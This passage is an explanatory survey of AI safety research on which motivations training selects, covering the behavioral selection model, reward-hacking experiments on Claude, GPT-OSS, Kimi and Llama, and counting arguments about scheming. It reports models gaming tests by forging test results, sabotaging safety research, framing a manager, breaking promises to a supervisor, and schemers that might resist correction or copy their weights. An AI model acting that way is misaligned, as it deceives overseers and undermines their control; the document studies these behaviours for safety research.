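Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, generalised these ideas in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). Their account does not require a network to search or to contain an explicit objective. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, which is any computation inside a model that affects the model's actions. A pattern can be as simple as adding a closing bracket after an opening one.

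A pattern's *influence* is how much the model's actions depend on it. One way to measure this is to remove the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and calculate the KL divergence between the action probabilities without it and with it. Suppose a pattern raises the probability of cheating on some task from 10% to 50%. Its influence on that task is then

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}\approx 0.37.$$

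In this model, training selects a pattern by increasing its influence. This suits gradient descent, which adjusts a single network.

A *motivation*, or "X-seeker", is a pattern that favours actions the model expects to lead to X. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a desire. It can cover any behaviour, because a model that always does Y could be called a Y-seeker. A motivation therefore explains something only if it helps predict what the model will do in a new situation.

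To work out which motivations training will strengthen, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of what a pattern's actions cause. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. The main path through the graph is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips

Training strengthens the patterns that produced the rewarded actions, so higher reward leads to influence in deployment, when people use the model for real work. In the graph, paperclips stand for any long-term goal that a model could achieve with enough power. A side branch shows the reward recorded in the log files, which does not affect training.

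A pattern's fitness is how much its actions increase its own influence in deployment. A motivation's position in the graph is often enough to predict its fitness. A competent paperclip-seeker will try to get high reward, because it needs influence in deployment to make paperclips. An agent that wants a high number in the log files is harder to predict. It will earn high reward and gain influence if its best option is to pass the tests, but if it can edit the log files directly, it can get what it wants without earning any reward.

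In general, selection favours agents that seek something correlated with being selected, provided that the correlation holds when they act on it. The agent that edits its log files breaks the correlation, much as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The same distinction applies to the two cleaning robots, because sweeping causes the clean floor that training rewards, while dust in the vacuum cleaner is an effect of cleaning the floor.

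### Three kinds of highly fit motivation

In this graph, three kinds of motivation can produce the highest possible reward.

| Kind | Why it is fit | Main weakness | Expected behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It aims at being selected, or at a close cause such as reward | It may take a reward even when this exposes its aim | It probably keeps doing whatever would be rewarded or selected |
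| Schemer | It needs influence to achieve a further aim | It may risk its influence for a chance to achieve that aim sooner | It seeks long-term power |
| Mixture of narrow drives | Each drive earns reward in some situations | It may have no useful drive in a new situation | It depends on the drives, and may look much like training |

*Reward-seekers* are the best-known fitness-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen published in January 2026, describes two others that are about as plausible. One seeks the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of all the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

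$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode (one complete attempt at a task), in which case every action has the same return. A model that seeks return on the action then behaves the same as one that seeks reward on the episode. The two can behave differently if actions are rewarded separately. The model that seeks return on the action may be safer, because it chooses each action only for that action's return, and it would be very hard to seize power with a single action.

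The other is an *influence-seeker*, which aims to have its own patterns guide the model in deployment and will give up reward to achieve this. Details of the training algorithm can favour it over a reward-seeker. Many algorithms limit how much a single update can change the model, so beyond some point extra reward brings no extra influence. Suppose rewards above 1 have no additional effect. A reward-seeker would choose a 10% chance of a reward of 20, worth 2 on average, over a certain reward of 1. But the gamble brings only a tenth as much influence on average, so training would favour a model that took the certain reward.

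A schemer wants influence as a means to a long-term goal, so it has to reason from that goal to the need for influence, and from there to the need for reward. Only the last step affects its behaviour during training, so the rest of the reasoning may fade or never develop, leaving a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research points out that an influence-seeker's willingness to give up reward might fade in the same way, since training on reward alone never requires it.

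A schemer is also less than perfectly fit if it has better ways to pursue its goal. It might copy its weights to another computer or do deliberately poor work on safety research, and it could lose its influence if developers noticed either. A schemer's goals can also differ between contexts. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus schemed for values related to animal welfare in some contexts and to avoiding harm in others, but rarely schemed at all.

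A mixture of narrow drives can do very well if training uses only a few kinds of reward. For example, with one fixed reward model and one type of test, a drive for each may be enough. The mixture does worse when training keeps adding new environments, because a model may then know what would earn reward but have no drive that makes it act on that knowledge. Training will strengthen whatever more general motivation makes it act. Similarly, language models learn general rules because they help with more texts than memorised passages do.

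One reader of the essay objected that this classification is little help in judging whether a model is safe, because all three kinds could behave well or badly in deployment, and a schemer might even be protecting good values. Mallen replied that schemers are far more dangerous than fitness-seekers, since a schemer with bad values would probably try to take over and one with good values would resist correction. That seems a good reason to distinguish the two, but the "mixture" category covers everything from harmless habits to a wish for power, so it is much less useful for predicting what a model will do.

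A schemer is a clear case of inner misalignment, because its final aim has nothing to do with the training objective. A pure reward-seeker is a less clear case, because it pursues almost exactly what training measured, and much of the fault lies in the reward. It can still be dangerous. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that fitness-seekers are safer than schemers because developers can often give them what they want without giving up much. They also have less reason than schemers to cooperate with each other. For example, a reward-seeker would report another copy of itself for cheating if that earned it a reward.

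A fitness-seeker has no reason to do good work where nobody can check it. This is a serious problem in safety research, where errors are hard to spot. If developers rely on such a model to make its successors safe, they may end up with convincing reports but poor safety. Outsiders might also bribe a fitness-seeker, because it is so easy to satisfy. A sufficiently powerful one might take control from people just to make sure it keeps getting its reward.

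### What one faulty test does to the intended motivation

Suppose developers ask a coding agent for a function that sorts numbers, and check it with ten tests, one of which mistakenly requires the output 1, 3, 2 for the list 3, 1, 2. An agent that aims to write correct code passes nine tests, while one that aims to pass tests adds a special case for that list and passes all ten. If the reward model scores both programs equally, the first agent gets less reward because it passed fewer tests, even though it did what the developers wanted.

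How much this matters depends on how common such problems are and how long training lasts. A simple process, ignoring the reward model, would change the influence of the two motivations in proportion to their rewards. Each faulty problem would then multiply the odds in favour of test-passing by 10/9, and other problems would leave them unchanged. If the intended motivation starts with 99% of the influence, test-passing overtakes it after 44 faulty problems, or about 4,400 problems in total if one in a hundred is faulty. After 1,000 problems at that rate, test-passing would have risen only from 1% to 2.8%.

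This calculation assumes that the test-passing motivation always leads to the special case. If the agent never tries a special case, the intended motivation is at no disadvantage. The 99% prior is also an assumption. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that the intended motivation could have a high prior, because human text and the developers' descriptions make it familiar to the model. Other factors, such as the number of possible long-term goals and the simplicity of each kind of motivation, may favour schemers or fitness-seekers.

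The intended motivation could also keep most of its influence if it were combined with a narrow drive. An agent that aims to write correct code, but habitually adds special cases for impossible tests, would earn full reward. Training might even leave the agent's aim unchanged and alter its beliefs, so that it mistakenly believed the developers wanted special cases. If the developers later explained that they didn't, this agent would stop adding them, but an agent that aimed only to pass tests would not.

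Developers can correct the test so that training no longer selects against the intended motivation. They can also tell the agent during training that special cases are allowed, so that an agent that follows instructions also earns full reward. This second method is called inoculation prompting.

### What the model leaves out

Which motivation an AI ends up with depends on how probable each motivation was beforehand (the prior) as well as on its fitness, because training stops long before it finds the best possible behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model of this process to Bayesian updating. Their model doesn't supply numbers for the prior, so it is better at showing which motivations training favours than how likely each one is.

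The order of events can matter too. An agent might try a crude form of cheating early in training, get caught, and never cheat again, even though a subtler form would have earned more reward. The graph describes a single episode, so it can't represent how the effect of each reward depends on the way earlier rewards changed the agent. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't be much help if most motivations form this way, as a series of adjustments to existing habits. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has a related view that reward shapes a model's habits without becoming its goal.

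The graph also assumes that the agent understands the consequences of its actions. Mistakes are likely to hurt schemers most, since they have to judge whether they are in training, in a test or in real use, while a model with a narrow drive to add special cases only has to recognise a faulty test. A schemer that correctly recognises 99% of the fake opportunities developers set up to catch it still has an 87% chance of falling for at least one out of 200.

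Perhaps the essay's largest omission is what a model might conclude by thinking about its own motivations. The editor who chose to feature the essay on the forum LessWrong noted this gap and expected such reflection to be one of the main influences on powerful AI systems. Mallen agreed in May 2026 that reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of their motivations. He compared it with human culture, which explains many human motivations that selection among our ancestors does not.

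Redwood Research gives two reasons why fitness-seeking may be especially unstable under reflection. First, a model that seeks reward now has little reason to preserve that aim for the future, so even a weak long-term goal might gradually replace it. Second, the idea of reward may not make much sense outside training. If a model that seeks reward on the current task gained full control over the reward process, it would be unclear what it should want.

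A new goal could spread between copies of a model without further training. Redwood Research describes how one copy might adopt an ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it on through shared notes or memory. In a milder case that has already happened, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X for a time, and the habit spread through text that Grok read there. The motivations that guide a model after months of use may therefore differ from the ones that training selected.

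## Experiments on whether rewarded cheating produces misaligned aims

To find out which motivation training has strengthened, researchers need a situation in which the possible motivations lead to different behaviour, as a maze with blue doors does for the door-seeker and the red-seeker. A model that cheats on coding tests may have learned particular tricks, a general drive for reward, or a broadly harmful character that also happens to cheat. These explanations fit the training record equally well but differ elsewhere:

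| What training strengthened | New task with an unfamiliar loophole | Unrewarded chance to harm someone | New belief that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular tricks | Tries the old tricks | No change | Little change |
| A drive for reward | Looks for the loophole | No change | More honest |
| A harmful character | May cheat | More harm | Little change |

An experiment also needs a comparison model that went through the same training with the loopholes closed, because any further training can change a model's behaviour.

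### Anthropic's experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking, which means earning reward through an exploit, has the same effect. They trained Claude models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

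The tasks had three loopholes. A program could exit with a success code before any test ran, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or change the test software's report to "passed". *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two ways the models learned about these loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that explained how the loopholes work.

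The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding rewards. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. The coding tasks rewarded none of this, so learned coding tricks can't explain it, and a drive for reward alone explains it poorly. Researchers reduced the effect by preventing the cheating, by adding varied safety training, and by telling the model during training that the exploit was allowed, which is called inoculation prompting.

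### Replications with open models

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of Britain's AISI, repeated the experiment with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt contained hints, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the four worst runs with hints, the rate of misaligned behaviour averaged only 4 to 6% across the tests. With synthetic documents instead of hints, the average was 6 to 13% in the runs where the model learned to cheat.

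Much of that came from a single test. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. It can then frame someone by inventing a violation. One 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of the time, but 39% of the time when the same training was repeated with a different random seed. Averages from one or two runs are therefore a poor guide to how strong the effect is.

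In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to cheat. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including the framing test and eight ratings by an automated auditor. The score rose during training when cheating took hold. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in models trained with the loopholes closed.

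### Models that cheated without wider misbehaviour

In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported the opposite result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling them about any exploits. Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without hints or documents, but these two models found their first ones fairly easily. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In one environment where it couldn't overwrite the tests, it replaced the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success.

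The cheating carried over to new tasks, but the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. Both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test of whether a model would disrupt a planned monitoring system, both before and after training.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. The models did well on tasks that resembled their training and often gave up elsewhere, whereas a strong drive for reward should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever a score could be gamed. In a maze task, for example, a model could have searched the files for the reward function and seen how to exploit it. The few times a model searched, it succeeded, but usually it tried its first idea and stopped. This pattern could also reflect limited ability, or the small penalty that Yudelson and Ivanov placed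 on long answers during training.

The set-ups differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Source of the exploits | Training tasks | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Hints or documents | Production coding tasks | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints or documents | Contest problems, three exploits | Patchy |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Hints, sometimes also documents | Problems with wrong tests | Clear |
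| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS, Kimi K2.5 | The model's own search | Varied coding tasks, many exploits | About zero |

The choice of model probably matters. In AISI's runs with hints, cheating hardly affected GPT-OSS-120b either. But GPT-OSS and Kimi both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour instead of using reinforcement learning.

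Another possible cause is the hints and documents. They present the exploits as examples of one thing, "reward hacking", which the model may already connect with bad AI. A model that discovers the same tricks by itself may learn them as separate skills. Hints alone also produced emergent misalignment, so synthetic documents aren't essential, but hints could activate the same concept. The variety of exploits might also matter. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a few memorised exploits could teach a model that it is a cheater, while many different ones teach only techniques. AISI's researchers instead expected more variety to produce a more general motivation and more misalignment. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

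A reader of the June study said that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through rewarded cheating had failed. If that is typical, the published results overstate how often rewarded cheating produces misalignment.

### Why permission can change what training favours

As *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains, inoculation prompting leaves the reward alone and changes which motivations can earn it.

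Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and that honest work passes 30% of the time while cheating always passes. If the prompt forbids cheating, a motivation to follow instructions earns 0.3 on average, while a motivation to pass the tests earns 1. If each motivation's influence grows in proportion to its reward, each problem multiplies the odds in favour of the test-passing motivation by about 3.3, and five problems multiply them by about 400. If the prompt allows cheating, both motivations earn 1 and the odds don't change. The model still learns to cheat, but a model that follows instructions can do so without becoming less obedient.

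In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models given an inoculation prompt kept cheating but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic also found inoculation prompting the most reliable of its remedies. AISI got less encouraging results when it compared six prompts on one small model, with one run per prompt. Misbehaviour on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts, but with so few runs this could be chance.

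Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse. They took a model that already cheated and added a prompt sternly forbidding cheating, which they continued to reward. On the account above, this should favour disobedience. Cheating dropped for a while and then recovered, but misalignment stayed near zero after about 50 training steps. The model never mentioned the prompt in its reasoning. It may have just learned to ignore that one instruction, which would require no change in its wider aims.

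Inoculation could also work by making what the model learns depend on the prompt. If wider misbehaviour appears only when the prompt is present, a test without the prompt will miss it. A low misbehaviour score after inoculation is therefore weaker evidence of good aims than it seems.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief could replace the inoculation prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. The model adopted this view, defending it in debates and rating its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. An inoculation prompt during training still helped.

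The documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break. They contained about 200 million tokens (pieces of words), far fewer than the model's pretraining data, and a larger or more specific set might work better. Even so, a model's statements about cheating can be a poor predictor of what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

### When thinking about reward might pay

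*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models how a drive for reward competes with ordinary skill at each task. It divides a model's attempts into those in which the model reasons about what earns reward and those in which it just does the task. Training favours whichever kind succeeds more often. Training also improves the skill behind each kind, and faster for the kind the model uses more.

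In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become a model's main strategy if it starts with a higher success rate than ordinary skill and training reinforces it before ordinary skill catches up. It can also do so if it starts with the same success rate and improves faster. If ordinary skill catches up first, the model may keep earning high reward without thinking about reward.

More environments can tip the balance if the habit of thinking about reward carries over between them. A simplified calculation shows how. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward and $\Delta$ the extra success this brings. Suppose there are $N$ environments, and each one passes on a fraction $c$ of its effect on this habit to every other. While $p$ is small,

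$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx\bigl[1+(N-1)c\bigr]\,\Delta\,p^2.$$

Starting from a share $p_0$, the habit takes over after a time of about $1/\bigl([1+(N-1)c]\,\Delta\,p_0\bigr)$. If ordinary skill doesn't carry over and needs a time $T$ to catch up, the habit has to take over before $T$. With $\Delta=0.2$, $c=0.1$ and $T=1{,}000$, this requires about 41 environments if the habit starts at 0.1% of attempts, and about 490 if it starts at 0.01%. The number of environments the habit needs is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share. The essay's simulations showed a similar trade-off, close to a straight line on log-log axes.

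The simulations assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skill. The essay includes no measurements of either in a real model, and its author proposes building small test models to get them. One reader objected that the simulations leave out the downsides of reasoning about reward. If it works only by drawing on ordinary skill, training might do better to improve that skill directly. Training on varied tasks in Yudelson and Ivanov's study didn't produce a strong general drive, although they suspect that the training was too short or not varied enough.

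In a toy model from the research group Geodesic, the strategies that the learner tries first get the most reinforcement, so its prior can determine which of several equally rewarded solutions it learns.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test of a drive for reward is to change what the model thinks will be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with synthetic documents instead of putting the information in the prompt, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test and choose what they think the testers want to see.

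The researchers trained two copies of a model on different documents. The first copy's documents said that the automated grader prefers one style of code, such as a compact way of building lists, and that users prefer another. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the model follows the grader's preference, the two copies should write in different styles. An earlier version of the experiment described only one party's preference, and it failed because models inferred that everyone else shared that preference.

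If $R_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users don't, and $R_2$ is how often it does when the preferences are reversed, the measure is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms allow a fair comparison of styles even when the model already uses them nearly always or hardly ever.

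Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, but the result means that the method can miss a preference they had tried to build in.

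They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a long run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The preference for the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. It changed much less when the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other, so later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents. OpenAI had also found that o3 reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight over part of this training.

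The same method can test honesty. In one case, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
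|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. If the model had simply had a fixed habit of lying or of honesty, its behaviour would not have changed so much with what it believed the grader wanted.

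The method also detected a change in GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, the same two models that Yudelson and Ivanov used, after Redwood Research trained them to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learned cheating tricks wouldn't explain this, because the choice of style involved no exploit. The results may still be compatible with Yudelson and Ivanov's. A model might readily follow a grader's preferences when it knows them, but not search hard for them in an unfamiliar task.

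The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents many times before models used the information reliably. The method also can't show why a model follows its grader's preferences, since a fitness-seeker that wants reward for itself and a schemer that wants to keep its influence would both do so. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that developers could separate some of these cases by credibly offering high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept even if that leads the developers to retrain it, while a model that wants influence in deployment should refuse and keep its aim hidden.

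### What comes from pretraining and what comes from reward

A second experiment by Jose and Stastny gives the clearest evidence for the role of prior knowledge. Learning to cheat doesn't normally change how often Llama judges ethical questions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who reason this way, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. The model then gave such reasons far more often than it did after the documents alone or the reinforcement learning alone. The reward was the same and never scored ethical views, so what spread along with the cheating depended on what the model already associated with cheating. AISI also found that in two of its four models, training on documents about exploits raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning.

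Comparing training runs that start from the same weights helps separate the effect of reward from that of prior knowledge. In one such comparison, Llama became more misaligned when training rewarded cheating than when the loopholes were closed. Attention to the grader also grew during reinforcement learning in o3 and in the models that Redwood Research trained to cheat. The models probably learned the concept of a grader in pretraining, but further training made them act on it more.

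Anthropic's main result fits two explanations. Reward may have strengthened a harmful character because that character was already inclined to cheat. Or it may have strengthened only the cheating, and the change spread to other traits that pretraining had linked with cheating. Both explanations predict wider misbehaviour, and that permission to cheat will reduce it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure before reinforcement learning whether a harmful character makes the model more likely to try the exploits. If it doesn't, rewarding the exploits would not have selected for that character.

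## Whether gradient descent picks the most numerous or the simplest solutions

When two aims earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one a model ends up with. A schemer, which behaves well in training to protect some other goal, may score as highly as a model with the goals its designers intended. The outcome must then depend on something else, such as the number of weight settings that produce each kind of model, how simple each kind is, or where training began.

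In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined arguments of this sort at length. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed model would be scheming to a substantial degree if it was somewhat better than human level, aware of its own situation and trained with ordinary methods. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

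### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

According to what Carlsmith calls the *strict counting argument*, training should, other things equal, produce a schemer, because more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming must want the coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer collects coins now to protect its goal from change, so it can want nearly anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that collecting coins really does protect the goal.

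The last step works only if training is about equally likely to produce each individual model, and Carlsmith doubts that it is. In a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner who picks at random is ten times as likely to eat Chinese food as Mexican. If the diner prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. If nobody knows the diner's preference, a sensible guess at the odds lies between ten to one and even. Training may likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class, however many different goals schemers could have.

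Even if scheming goals vastly outnumber other goals, gradient descent might easily overcome the imbalance. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still in play. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may take more than a million. But this helps only if something in training distinguishes schemers from other models. If both earn the same reward and are equally easy to build and run, extra steps won't separate them. Carlsmith hopes that a schemer's additional reasoning is enough of a disadvantage for training to favour a model without it.

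The argument that sways Carlsmith is the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility of scheming deserves significant weight. The number of ways still matters a little. A model could also behave well in training because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, but nobody worries about this because it is one odd goal among many. Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled and informal.

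### How much a simpler goal would save

Simplicity is another possible tie-breaker. So many goals can motivate scheming that some are probably very simple, and training might favour a model that has less to store. Carlsmith warns that people use "simple" in different senses. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, means the length of the program someone would have to write to do what the network does. Carlsmith mostly means the number of weights the network needs for the job. Some people also call a kind of model simple merely because it is likely, which makes "training favours simple models" a tautology.

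If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of its capacity to store 10,000 concepts such as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million weights. A schemer doesn't save those weights, because it also needs the concepts of honesty and reward to pretend to be aligned. It can save only on the weights that turn an existing concept into a goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

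How much 50 bits matter depends on why simplicity matters. A simpler goal might free weights that the model can use to earn more reward, but 50 weights in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. Alternatively, training might favour simplicity directly, apart from its effect on reward. If each extra bit halves a model's chances, being 50 bits simpler multiplies the schemer's odds by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

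If gradient descent picks the simplest solutions, however, a schemer also needs extra bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour and determines when it stops pretending. Carlsmith raises this possibility but doesn't quantify it. Fifty bits is only about six characters of text, so the extra reasoning could easily add more bits than the simpler goal removes.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

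A network *overfits* when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope point out that a counting argument seems to prove that all large networks overfit. The argument is that there are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises must give fairly specific answers to new examples, while one that overfits can give almost any answer. Training should therefore produce a network that overfits.

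Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers (counting from 0 to 9,999) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of these networks get all 992 training problems right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of them that also gets more than half of the other problems right was too small for standard software to compute. Calculating with logarithms gives roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Choosing uniformly at random among the networks that fit the training problems would essentially never produce one that can add, but training does.

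The counting argument also implies that wider networks generalise worse, because they can represent more functions (ways of assigning outputs to inputs). In practice they usually generalise better, at least when developers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to suit the width. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments are unsound here. They reject the hazy version too, because there also seemed to be many ways to overfit, and many researchers worried about overfitting until experiments proved them wrong.

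They make a similar reply to the simplicity argument. An overfitting network could output the same value for every input outside its training set, which sounds simpler than answering correctly. They argue that if this simplicity doesn't show that networks overfit, a schemer's freedom to have a simple goal doesn't show that networks scheme.

### Why equal chances depend on the description

Both counting arguments rely on the *principle of indifference*, which treats all possibilities as equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The principle works for the faces of a die because people design dice to land on each face equally often. If we apply it instead to the angles at which a die might come to rest, it implies that the die will often balance on a corner. And if we count only two possibilities, that something happens or that it doesn't, it gives every event a probability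 of one half.

*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

| What is uniformly random | Chance of a longer chord |
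|---|---|
| The chord's two endpoints | 1/3 |
| The chord's distance from the centre, along a random radius | 1/2 |
| The position of the chord's midpoint in the circle | 1/4 |

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and we can tell which method is right only if we know how someone draws the chord. Similarly, a count of goals depends on how we divide up the possible goals.

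One reader replied that almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possible goals makes those that are good for people a tiny fraction of the total. The essay's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likewise compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have evolved, which ignores how selection builds on what already works. Still, the 2026 essay's author accepts that counting gives some evidence, though less the further it is from how training works, which seems a fairer conclusion than that it gives none.

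### Whether a model has a separate slot for its goal

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed saving the principle of indifference by applying it only to the things that explain everything else. If a model had a separate slot for its goal, and its behaviour followed from whatever the slot contained, one could count goals without counting behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

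Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to build such a slot. A planner that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one, and it can't take shortcuts that suit a particular task. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They think behaviour comes from many habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is only a convenient summary of that behaviour.

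Even an explicit internal objective might not turn a system into a schemer. In one thought experiment, a hospital planner samples N surgical plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With a very large N, the winner might be a plan to clean the operating room forever and never operate. Best-of-N selection finds this kind of exploit. The winner wouldn't be a plan to blackmail the hospital, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical records and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

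Belrose and Pope add that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But this doesn't solve the original problem, because in the maze where every training door is red, the door-seeker and the red-seeker will behave differently if a door is painted blue, whether or not either has a goal slot. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

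### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. They counted functions, but many different programs can compute the same function, and simple functions have the most programs. Suppose a network's weights hold $L$ bits and a certain kind of solution fixes $k$ of them. The other bits can take any value, so

$$\text{number of weight settings}=2^{L-k},$$

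and every extra bit that a solution needs halves its share.

Storing the answers to the 992 addition problems takes about 14,200 bits, since each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums and takes about 14.3 bits. If a general method for addition takes 1,000 bits, the networks that use it outnumber the ones that memorise by about $2^{13{,}000}$ to one, although the networks that memorise compute many more distinct functions. Counting networks therefore predicts that they generalise. It also explains why more data helps, because extra examples lengthen the table of answers but not the general method.

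In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting solutions and measuring their simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. In his example, a schemer's program can begin "the goal is" and take its goal from whatever bits come next, because nearly any goal will do for a schemer. That program is shorter than one that has to spell out "helpfulness".

Another reader pointed to experiments by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an agent learned to run to the right of a video game level because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to teach the agent to seek it. Byrnes accepts that such agents don't scheme, but a capable schemer would fetch the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't remove the schemer's aim. Byrnes also grants that deception takes extra computation, which counts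 somewhat against schemers.

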